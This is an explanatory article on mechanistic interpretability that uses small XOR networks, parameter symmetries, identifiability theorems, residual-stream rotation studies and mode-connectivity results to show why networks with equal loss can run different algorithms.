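# Why neural networks with equal loss can implement different algorithms

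## What it means for two networks to have the same loss and different algorithms

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the average error of the network's outputs over a set of examples. The loss measures only the outputs and doesn't directly constrain how the network computes them, so two networks can reach the same loss on the same task through different internal steps.

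This matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps from the weights and activity of trained networks. The work is slow, and researchers often study only a single network. But a network's initial weights are random, and usually so is the order of its training examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and training again with a new seed gives a network with different weights and often much the same performance. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that use the same language-model architecture and the same data end up with the same attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another.

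### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a very small task that is enough to show the problem. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The networks below each have two hidden units and add no constant at the output. Their units apply relu(x), which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Network A: relu(a + b) − 2 relu(a + b − 1)

Network B: relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

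| a | b | XOR | A, unit 1: relu(a+b) | A, unit 2: relu(a+b−1) | A, output | B, unit 1: relu(a−b) | B, unit 2: relu(b−a) | B, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks get all four cases exactly right, so both have zero loss. Network A counts the inputs that are on, then uses its second unit to cancel the count when it reaches two. Network B's units each measure how far one input exceeds the other, and their sum is the absolute difference |a − b|. The hidden layers also discard different information. In A, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical hidden values, so no later computation could recover which input was on. B preserves that distinction but produces identical hidden values for (0,0) and (1,1).

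We can show the difference using only the four training inputs by intervening on the hidden units. If we run each network on (0,0) but overwrite its first hidden unit with the value that unit takes on (1,1), network A now outputs 2, while B still outputs 0. Researchers call this an interchange intervention and use it to find out what information a part of a network carries.

The two networks give different outputs when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1. At (½, ½), network A gives relu(1) − 2 relu(0) = 1, and network B gives 0. Over the whole unit square, A's output exceeds B's by twice the distance from the input to the nearest edge, so the networks agree everywhere on the boundary. A tester who held one input at 0 or 1 and varied the other from 0 to 1 would therefore find no difference. The training data does not determine which network is right at the centre, because XOR is undefined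 there.

### Four kinds of sameness

"The same network" can mean several things, and it helps to put them in order of strength.

Equal weights, in the same architecture, is the strictest. It guarantees that everything else about the two networks matches too.

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) calls two networks strictly equivalent if f(x) = f′(x) for every x in the input domain. Strictly equivalent networks can have different weights. For instance, exchanging the two hidden units of network B rearranges its weights but leaves the sum unchanged. Bali and colleagues point out that one can exchange any two units in a hidden layer this way if one adjusts the surrounding weights to match. Strict equivalence also depends on the choice of domain. A and B are strictly equivalent on the four corners of the square but not on the whole square.

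Having equal outputs on the training data is a weaker condition, and it is the one A and B satisfy when the domain is the whole square.

Equal loss is the weakest of the four, because networks that make errors on different inputs can have the same average error. For example, relu(a + b) − relu(a + b − 1) and relu(2 − a − b) − relu(1 − a − b) are two more networks of the same size. The first computes OR and gets only (1,1) wrong. The second computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and gets only (0,0) wrong. Each is off by 1 on one of the four training inputs, so both have a mean squared error of ¼ on XOR, but they disagree on (0,0) and (1,1).

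With squared error, the last two kinds of sameness coincide when the loss is zero, since every output must then equal its target. Networks can reach zero loss on small exact tasks, but a language model's loss stays above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly, and two models with equal loss may make their mistakes on different sentences.

In practice, researchers rarely have exact equality of any kind, so they use approximate versions, such as requiring two classifiers to always choose the same top class. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* notes that such approximate relations need not be transitive, so one network may match a second, and the second a third, without the first matching the third. Many interpretability experiments report equal accuracy instead of equal loss, which is a cruder comparison because accuracy ignores how confident or how nearly right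 each answer was.

### Algorithms, circuits and levels of description

None of the four kinds of sameness is defined in terms of algorithms. Here an algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities that a network computes between input and output, at a stated level of detail. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that carries out an algorithm or one step of it. This usage follows *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which describes circuits as subgraphs of a network made up of tightly linked features and the weights between them. Features are the properties of the input that the network represents.

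*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses causal models to make the qualification about detail precise. A causal model has an input, a set of hidden variables, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the input and earlier variables. A circuit for a task is a causal model with real-valued variables whose output matches the network's on every input in the task. An interpretation is a second, usually smaller, causal model together with a map from the circuit's variables to its own. The map must preserve cause and effect, so that an intervention on the circuit corresponds to an intervention on the interpretation.

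The person who writes an interpretation chooses how many variables it has. At one extreme, a single variable computes the whole answer, so networks A and B share the algorithm "compute XOR" with every other network that solves the task. At the other extreme, every neuron is a variable, and almost any change of weights yields a new algorithm. The useful descriptions lie in between. For example, a description with one variable for the number of inputs that are on fits A but not B.

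Sun and Toneva tested whether intermediate levels can be told apart. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They designed six solutions by hand for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways. The other two look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any two counts match. They produced 100 variants of each solution, with different architectures and weights but the same underlying solution, and all 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy. They measured how close two networks were by how well a linear map predicts one network's internal activity from the other's, and used this to score pairs of solutions. The score approaches 1 when a network is no closer to variants of its own solution than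 to a network from the other solution, and 0 when it is always closer to variants of its own. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding solutions.

Two of the sorting networks share a first step but differ in what follows, so whether they "use the same algorithm" has no single answer. The experiment shows that the coarse difference can be measured in the activations. It doesn't show which solutions training would find, because the authors wrote the solutions themselves.

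Computer scientists were asking when two programs implement the same algorithm long before the question became pressing for neural networks. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky describes a range of possible answers, from treating no two programs as the same to treating all programs that perform the same operation as the same. TheLATTER would merge quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods that sort a list in quite different ways. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) go further in *When are two algorithms the same?*, arguing that no precise equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One version divides 21 by 6 to get a remainder of 3, while another subtracts 6 repeatedly, reaching 3 by way of 15 and 9. Reasonable people disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. On a simple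 machine that writes numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. They also hold that the answer can depend on what one wants the algorithm for, and they construct chains of small modifications that lead from one algorithm to a plainly different one with no obvious place to draw the line.

It makes sense to choose a level of description before comparing trained networks, and to report it with the result. The map from neurons to high-level variables also needs limits. Sun and Toneva cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that, under mild assumptions, if any map is allowed, every circuit counts as an implementation of the proposed algorithm, so claiming that a particular circuit implements it tells us nothing.

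### The same behaviour with different internals

A and B compute different functions, and better testing, on inputs such as (½, ½), would have shown this. The same is not true of all networks that have equal loss but different algorithms, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample.

The comparison uses two noisy systems, each with four binary units. In the recurrent system, each unit takes the other three as input and computes their parity, which is 1 when an odd number of them are on. The four units compute it correctly with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The feed-forward system is a chain in which the first unit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and each later unit copies the one before it with probability about 0.697. The experimenter sets unit 1, waits for two updates, and reads unit 1 of the recurrent system or unit 3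 of the chain.

Without noise, one update of the recurrent system leaves units 2, 3 and 4 each holding a parity that includes the original value of unit 1. Each of the other three starting values appears in exactly two of those parities. When unit 1 then takes the parity of units 2, 3 and 4, these pairs cancel, leaving only unit 1's original value, the input. The chain gets the same result by passing the input from unit 1 to unit 2 and then to unit 3.

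The two systems are also equally noisy. If a unit is right with probability p, its fidelity is 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect unit. Fidelities multiply along the path from input to output. The recurrent system gives 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155, and the two links of the chain, at about 0.394 each, give the same product. In both systems, the output therefore equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578, from all 16 starting states, so no number of input-output trials at this delay can distinguish them.

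Looking at the internal units quickly distinguishes the two systems. After the first update, unit 2 of the chain holds a noisy copy of the input, while unit 2 of the recurrent system holds a noisy parity of three values. He and colleagues calculate that recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct system after about 17 trials, and that recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. The systems also differ in integrated information, which measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states would be lost if it were cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent system has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has 0.

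The match holds only at the two-update delay. After one update or three, the two systems differ in input-output behaviour, so "identical behaviour" here means identical for a specified input, output and waiting time. He and colleagues also prove that for every recurrent network of this kind, and any chosen delay, there is a feed-forward network with the same input-output behaviour. The proof builds the feed-forward network by copying the recurrent one once per time step, so both go through the same intermediate quantities, one in successive layers and the other in successive time steps. At the level of those quantities they run the same algorithm, whereas the parity network and the chain run different ones.

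### Strong and weak universality

These examples show that different algorithms can produce equal loss, and even equal behaviour. But people wrote all of the examples by hand, and training might favour one solution so heavily that the alternatives never appear. The claim that training does something like this is called universality, and Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but that each model implements them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on a family of algebraic tasks that includes modular addition, and concluded that the results supported the weak form and counted against the strong one. Bali and colleagues consider the question unresolved for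 language models.

The boundary between strong and weak universality depends on the level of description. Suppose every network trained on XOR formed a count, but some stored it in one unit and others spread it over several. A researcher who asked only about the count would report strong universality, while one who asked about individual units would report weak universality. A claim that a circuit replicates, meaning that it reappears in an independently trained network, is therefore incomplete without a statement of how much of the circuit has to reappear.

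In practice, we want to judge whether a circuit found in one trained network is likely to appear in another network trained to the same loss. Once the level of detail is settled, we first check whether the two networks differ only by a relabelling or rescaling of their parts, as B differs from its copy with the units exchanged. If so, they implement the same algorithm. If not, we check whether a path of low loss through the space of weights joins the two solutions, how much of that space each solution occupies, and which solutions the training method tends to find among those that fit the data equally well. We can use all four checks to predict whether the circuit will appear, and we can test the prediction on independently trained networks.

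## First check: differences that are only parameter symmetries

A parameter symmetry is a change of weights that leaves a network's output the same on every input, such as swapping network B's two hidden units. If a symmetry turns one trained network into another, any circuit in the first is also in the second, under different labels or on a different scale, even though the two networks' weights may look unrelated.

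### The main symmetries

Some of the symmetries below are specific to transformers, so we first describe the parts involved. Each word in a text has a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An attention head multiplies this list by matrices Q, K and V to get the word's query, key and value. The match between one word's query and another's key determines how much of the second word's value the head copies to the first. The head then multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, O, and adds it to the first word's stream.

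| Part of the network | Change of weights | Why the function stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of one layer | Reorder the units together with their weights | v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ = v₂h₂ + v₁h₁ |
| ReLU unit | Multiply incoming weights and bias by c > 0, divide outgoing weights by c | (v/c) relu(c(w·x + b)) = v relu(w·x + b) |
| Tanh unit | Reverse the sign of incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights | −v tanh(−(w·x + b)) = v tanh(w·x + b) |
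| Attention head, queries and keys | Q → QM, K → K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible M | QM M⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ |
| Attention head, values and output | V → VN, O → O(N⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible N | VN N⁻¹Oᵀ = VOᵀ |
| Residual stream | Rotate everything written to the stream by R, and undo R wherever a layer reads it | norm(xR) = norm(x)R |

Most of these symmetries follow from one rule, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. If two matrices are multiplied with no nonlinearity between them, we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the product. If a nonlinear function σ separates them, the inserted matrix g must satisfy σ(gz) = g′σ(z) for some g′ that the next layer can undo. With ReLU, g can only reorder units and rescale them by positive factors. With tanh, it can only reorder units and flip their signs. The query-key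 and value-output products contain no nonlinearity, so an attention head's weights can change in many more ways than a hidden unit's without affecting what the network computes. We can also reorder the heads in a layer.

Many current language models use a rotary position encoding, which removes most of the query-key freedom. It replaces the product QKᵀ with QRKᵀ, where R rotates pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the distance between the two words. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that M now cancels only if all it does is rotate and rescale each of these pairs. In a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the free numbers in M from 4,096 to 64. The rotary encoding doesn't affect the value-output freedom.

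The last row of the table depends on how the network normalises the stream. RMS normalisation divides a word's list of numbers by their root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change. It then multiplies each number by a learned gain. Unequal gains break the symmetry, so one must first absorb them into the matrices that read the result. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the list, and one must absorb this subtraction into the weight matrices too before an arbitrary rotation is possible.

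### Counting the copies

A tanh layer of n units has n! orderings and 2ⁿ choices of sign, so there are n! × 2ⁿ weight settings for the same function, provided no two units are duplicates and none is idle. Take f(x) = 3 tanh(x + 1) − tanh(2x), which has two hidden units. The sign choices give four ways to write it:

- 3 tanh(x + 1) − tanh(2x)
- −3 tanh(−x − 1) − tanh(2x)
- 3 tanh(x + 1) + tanh(−2x)
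- −3 tanh(−x − 1) + tanh(−2x)

A network with one hidden layer of two tanh units has 2! × 2² = 8 equivalent copies, because the units can go in either order and each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights can all be negated without changing the network's output. Three units give 48 copies, and ten give about 3.7 billion. A ReLU network has infinitely many, because a unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by any positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number.

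The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the networks differ. The first and last lines above define the same function, but every weight in one is the negative of its counterpart in the other. Averaging them makes every weight zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input. This will matter when we look at paths between solutions.

### The two XOR networks

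No symmetry turns XOR network A into network B, because a symmetry would preserve the output on every input and the two disagree at (½, ½).

We can also prove it from the weights, without knowing an input on which the networks disagree. Reordering the units and rescaling them by positive numbers can't change how many outgoing weights are negative. Network A has one, the −2 on its second unit, and B has none. The incoming weights also rule it out, because both of A's units have weights (1, 1), and no positive multiple of that equals B's (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These symmetries therefore can't explain the difference between A and B.

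### When equal functions force equal weights

We know that symmetries preserve the function. The converse, that two networks with the same function must differ only by a symmetry, holds for some architectures, and Sussmann proved the classic case in 1992. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states it for networks of the form

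f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₙ tanh(bₙx + cₙ).

Such a network has redundant units if any of these conditions holds:

- some outgoing weight aᵢ is zero, so the unit has no effect
- some incoming weight bᵢ is zero, so the unit is constant
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias
- one unit's incoming weight and bias are the negatives of another's

Sussmann showed that these are the only ways a network of this kind can have more units than its function needs. If two networks meet none of the conditions and compute the same function on every input, reordering units and flipping signs turns one into the other.

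*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel) extends this to tanh networks with any number of layers. The proof uses complex inputs, for which tanh goes to infinity at a row of evenly spaced points. The spacing and position of the row for a first-layer unit determine its incoming weight and bias, up to sign. The infinities of second-layer units pile up around those of the first layer, those of the third pile up around the second, and so on. Counting these levels gives the depth, and working through them gives the weights. In principle, then, someone who knew the exact output for every input could reconstruct the whole network. The proof requires every weight to be nonzero, the biases in a layer to differ in absolute value, and certain ratios of weights not to be simple fractions. Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions, but a hand-written circuit with weights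 such as 0, 1 and −2 does not. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) addresses the same question for other S-shaped functions.

Within the class these theorems cover, two networks that compute the same function everywhere are relabelled copies, so they run the same algorithm at any level of description that ignores labels and signs. Different algorithms require either redundant units or functions that agree on the data but differ elsewhere. The parity network and the chain in the previous section are not a counterexample, because their units are binary and noisy, and the two systems match only at one delay.

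In networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units, redundant units also leave little room for different algorithms. Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that deletes units without effect, folds constant units into the output bias and merges duplicates. After a final step that fixes signs and order, any two networks that compute the same function have identical weights. Redundancy therefore only adds idle, duplicated or mutually cancelling units around one core computation. If two such networks have different cores, their outputs must differ on some input, and a researcher who suspects two algorithms should look for that input. Although networks with redundant units occupy a negligible share of weight space, Farrugia-Roberts warns against dismissing them, because training doesn't pick weights at random and may favour functions that need fewer units.

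### Where the theorems stop

ReLU networks are harder to check. A first-layer ReLU unit with two inputs switches on along the line where its total input crosses zero. Zhao and colleagues report a result by Petzka and colleagues that covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, as long as no two units share a line. Network A meets this condition, but Network B does not because both of its units switch at a = b.

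Shared lines matter because ReLU units can then stand in for one another. For any number z, relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, and this makes it possible to compute B's function by another route. Consider a third network:

Network C: 2 relu(a − b) − relu(a) + relu(b)

On the unit square, relu(a) = a and relu(b) = b, so C outputs 2 relu(a − b) − (a − b), which equals |a − b|. C and B therefore agree at every point of the square, but they compute the output differently. As we saw earlier, swapping B's hidden values between (0,0) and (1,1) has no effect. If we run C on (0,0) and overwrite its unit relu(a) with the value from (1,1), the output changes from 0 to −1. Adding relu(−a) to C and subtracting relu(−b) extends the agreement to the whole plane, for a total of five units. Even on the square, C uses three units where B uses two, so in this case redundant units allow a different algorithm for the same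 function.

Deeper ReLU networks have further freedoms that reordering and rescaling don't explain. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four sources:

- A unit may never switch on, whatever the input, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two units in neighbouring layers may never be on together, so the weight between them doesn't matter.
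- A later layer may flatten a distinction that earlier layers computed.
- The activations that reach a unit may lie in a flat slice of the available space, so that several sets of incoming weights give the same response.

Most of these only allow changes to weights that have no effect on the output. The third is more relevant here because it lets the earlier layers compute different intermediate quantities without changing the output.

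To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of weights for each of several architectures and counted the independent ways that small weight changes alter the function. A count below the maximum indicates a hidden symmetry. In networks with four layers, 25% of the sets reached the maximum when the input and hidden layers had 5 units each, 48% with 10 units and 66% with 15. With six layers, the shares fell to 1%, 3% and 5%. These networks were untrained, so the figures can't be taken as rates for trained models, but they suggest that hidden symmetries are common in deep, narrow ReLU networks.

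The general case for ReLU is a well-known open problem with only partial results, according to Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. For transformers, Tran and colleagues restate a theorem about one layer of attention. If each head's matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product QKᵀ, then two layers with the same function differ only in the order of their heads and in the matrices M and N. They prove a counterpart for rotary encodings, with the smaller set of M. For stacks of layers, Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Henry and colleagues for a simplified attention without the softmax, the function that turns query-key matches into proportions. With the softmax, the result is a conjecture with some numerical support.

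Whatever the architecture, the theorems assume exactly equal functions. Trained networks compute at best nearly equal functions, and these can have very different weights, even after accounting for symmetries. For example, 100 tanh(x + 0.01) − 100 tanh(x) and 50 tanh(x + 0.02) − 50 tanh(x) never differ by more than 0.004, but no reordering or sign flip turns outgoing weights of ±100 into ±50. Both subtract one tanh curve from a slightly shifted copy, so few people would call them different algorithms. But the theorems don't rule out networks that compute nearly equal functions in less similar ways. If two language models match only to within some small loss, uniqueness results are at best suggestive evidence that they use the same algorithm.

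### Aligning trained networks

Independently trained networks don't match exactly, so researchers align them by searching for the symmetry that brings them closest, then examine the remaining differences. Aligning hidden units means scoring every unit of the first network against every unit of the second and finding the one-to-one pairing with the best total score. Fast algorithms can find this pairing exactly. Tran and colleagues describe two scoring methods from Ainsworth and colleagues. Weight matching compares the units' weights and needs no data. Activation matching runs the same inputs through both networks and compares how the units respond.

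Reordering the units in one layer of a deep network also reorders the incoming weights of the next layer. Weight matching therefore has to revisit the layers in turn, and it can stop at a pairing that is far from the best, even though changing any single layer's pairing would not improve it.

For the residual stream, the usual method is to fit a rotation. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations on the same text, one row per word, with the mean of each column subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that minimises ‖YR − X‖ among those that preserve all lengths and angles (rotations, possibly combined with a reflection). An exact solution is R = LTᵀ, where LSTᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX.

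A poor match after alignment may come from a faulty alignment rather than a different mechanism. Suppose we copy an attention head, then multiply its queries by a random invertible matrix M and its keys by the inverse transpose of M. The two heads' queries and keys will look unrelated when compared separately, although QKᵀ is unchanged. Tran and colleagues criticise an earlier method for matching transformers because it overlooked this symmetry. Redundant units can also cause a poor match. If one network uses a single unit where another uses two identical ones, a one-to-one pairing has to leave a unit without a good match.

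Some of these mistakes can be avoided by comparing quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged, such as QKᵀ, and by testing the search on a network scrambled by a known symmetry. If the search can't undo the scrambling, its failure to align two separately trained networks is little evidence that they differ. Even if it can, it may still miss a match between separately trained networks, which are harder to align than a network and its scrambled copy. The opposite danger, discussed in the previous section, is that a sufficiently flexible map will make anything match. Orthogonal maps are fairly safe because they can't stretch or discard any direction.

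### Are trained transformers rotated copies?

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) makes the strong claim that independently trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. If so, a researcher who looks for a known feature at the same coordinates in a second network, without first aligning the two, will miss it.

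McCann tested this at two scales. The smaller test used a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that reads strings of three kinds of bracket. At each position, the model outputs the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. McCann trained five versions from different seeds with shared input and output weights that stayed fixed, and five more without any shared weights. The larger test used nine public Pythia language models with 71 million parameters each, trained from different seeds.

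The main tool was a sparse autoencoder, which interpretability researchers use to break activations down into features. Its encoder detects which directions from a large dictionary are present, and its decoder adds them up to rebuild the activations. McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed, applied it to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. McCann then fitted a rotation on one batch of activations and repeated the test. The bracket-model figures below are from the seeds with shared input and output weights.

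| Measure | Bracket models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, no rotation | Below 0 at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity, no rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The bracket models that shared no weights gave similar reconstruction results, from 0.965 to 0.987 after rotation. The stream also rotates during a single training run. When an autoencoder trained on an early checkpoint of one Pythia model was applied to the final checkpoint, a rotation raised its explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73.

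These results make a good case for fitting a rotation before comparing two residual streams, but they are much weaker evidence that the networks are otherwise the same. The jump in explained variance is the most striking figure. However, when McCann fed the bracket models' autoencoders random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, the explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98. An autoencoder can evidently score well on activations that match the real ones only in these two statistics. The correlation of feature activity is a more demanding test because it measures whether a feature responds to the same words in both networks. This correlation improves a lot with rotation but remains well short of 1.

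McCann also shows that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones. In Pythia, their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 predicted for random rotations in 512 dimensions. This result supports the idea that training has no preferred set of axes, but it doesn't measure how much the networks have in common. If each network's coordinates are oriented at random, the fitted rotation will look random whether or not the networks share any features.

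Before any rotation, the decoder directions from different Pythia seeds matched with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. McCann takes this to mean that the decoders align while the encoders don't, but the result is hard to reconcile with the other reported numbers. A random rotation should move the decoder directions too, and in 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among several thousand unrelated ones has a cosine of only about 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and kept many of their initial directions, though this is a guess. That would inflate the match regardless of how similar the language models are.

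The most direct test of a shared mechanism used the bracket models. McCann aligned four of the networks with the fifth by searching over reorderings, rescalings and rotations. In three of the four pairs, the outputs agreed to within a threshold set in advance. But the worst-matching weight matrix in each pair had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, far above the threshold of 0.001. McCann then replaced ten components, one at a time, with their average outputs and compared the effects across networks. The correlation was 0.52 to 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99.

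That last result could have either of two explanations. The networks may divide the computation among their components differently, in which case a circuit found in one would replicate in the others only in outline. Or the search may have paired the wrong components, which would lower the correlation even between networks with identical circuits. Some of the weight mismatch is certainly irrelevant to the mechanism, since two of the reference network's eight attention heads barely affected the output but had weights about as large as those of working heads. Pairing the heads by where they attend on the same strings, and then comparing the effects of removing them, would help distinguish the two explanations.

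## Second check: whether a low-loss path joins the two networks

If no symmetry turns one trained network into the other, the next step is to check whether a low-loss path joins them. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and each point has a loss. Two networks are mode connected if the loss stays low along some continuous path between them, and linearly mode connected if it stays low along the straight line between them.

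The points on the straight line between weights θ₁ and θ₂ are the weighted averages (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the same weighted average of the losses at the ends:

barrier = max over t of [ L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − (1 − t)L(θ₁) − tL(θ₂) ]

Some papers subtract the plain mean of the two end losses instead. The two versions agree when the ends have equal loss, as they do here.

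### Curved paths

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found that independently trained networks can usually be joined by a simple curve or a chain of straight segments with nearly constant loss. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to find such a curve. The path is (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₃ + t²θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two networks and θ₃ is a third point. The method keeps θ₁ and θ₂ fixed and trains θ₃ until randomly chosen points on the path have low loss.

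A network with spare units can hold two solutions at once, which helps explain why these paths exist. Suppose we give XOR network A two extra hidden units with outgoing weights of zero. We can reach network B in two steps:

1. Change the idle units' incoming weights to those of B's units. This has no effect on the output.
2. Lower the outgoing weights of A's units to zero while raising those of B's units from zero to 1.

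During the second step, the output is (1 − t) times A's output plus t times B's. Both networks are correct on all four training inputs, so the loss is zero throughout. The path still leads from a network that counts its inputs to one that compares them, and the output at (½, ½) falls steadily from 1 to 0 along it.

Lubana and colleagues cite a theorem by Şimşek and colleagues that applies to networks with certain smooth activation functions. If every layer has at least one more unit than the task requires, a continuous path of zero loss joins any two zero-loss solutions. This holds regardless of how either solution works, so finding a curved path between two large networks provides very little evidence about whether they share a circuit.

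### Straight lines and the permutation conjecture

Requiring the low-loss path to be a straight line makes the test harder to pass, but the results are misleading unless we align the networks first. We saw earlier that averaging two equivalent tanh networks can cancel every weight. Similarly, averaging network B with a copy whose two units are swapped cancels the incoming weights, which creates a loss barrier of ½ on XOR between two copies of the same network.

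In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that a suitable reordering (permutation) of the units removes every barrier between networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, so that the straight line between any two has low loss. Ainsworth and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2022, but only for networks that used layer normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than the usual design, as *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) points out. Jordan and colleagues then extended the demonstration to other kinds of normalisation and to networks without any.

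The conjecture remains unproved. Kiss and colleagues aligned pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers and still found large barriers at the standard width and at twice that width. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) notes that connectivity between aligned image classifiers improves with width and worsens with depth. The remaining barriers don't refute the conjecture, because finding the best permutation is computationally intractable in general and the approximate searches may have missed it.

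*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves, for a family of networks without nonlinearities, that reordering hidden units can allow a zero-loss path between two solutions that had none. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by one square matrix and then another, and the product of the matrices must equal an invertible target. Neither matrix can then have a determinant of zero, so no zero-loss path joins a solution whose first matrix has a positive determinant to one where it is negative. Exchanging two hidden units in one of the solutions reverses the sign of that determinant, and a zero-loss path then exists. The path may be curved, so this result is weaker than what Entezari and colleagues conjectured.

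### Transformers need more than permutations

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, tested whether the remaining barriers between transformers come from symmetries that permutations don't cover. They trained small vision transformers from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and two six-layer versions of the language model GPT-2 on books. They then aligned the networks in different ways and measured the barrier on test data after each alignment.

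| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with a rotation of the residual stream | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with a rotation of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Allowing a rotation completely removed the barrier between the vision transformers. A researcher who had tried only permutations would have reported a barrier and might have concluded that the two networks worked differently. For GPT-2, the remaining barrier of 0.41 is much smaller than the original barrier but still substantial. With the usual natural-log loss, the typical probability assigned to the correct next word-piece is about a third lower at the worst point on the path than at its ends.

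The learned alignments deserve some caution because Theus and colleagues trained the rotation and the permutations to lower the loss of networks near the middle of the line. These changes preserve the second network's function, but a rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and training chooses them to make the averaged network work. They also mention an argument by Ito and colleagues that alignments learned from the loss may fit one pair of networks too closely and fail to extend to a third. However, the learned rotations differed only slightly from those found by weight matching, and the permutations barely changed, so training mostly refined a match that weight matching had already found.

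### The barrier between the two XOR networks

Networks A and B are small enough for us to try every alignment. There are two ways to match their hidden units. If we match them in the order given and average the weights, we get

relu(a) − ½ relu(b − ½)

| a | b | XOR | Output of the average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.5625 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
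| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |

The mean squared error is about 0.53, the highest on the line. Because A and B have zero loss, 0.53 is also the barrier. The other matching swaps the roles of a and b and gives the same value. A network that always answered ½ would have an error of only 0.25.

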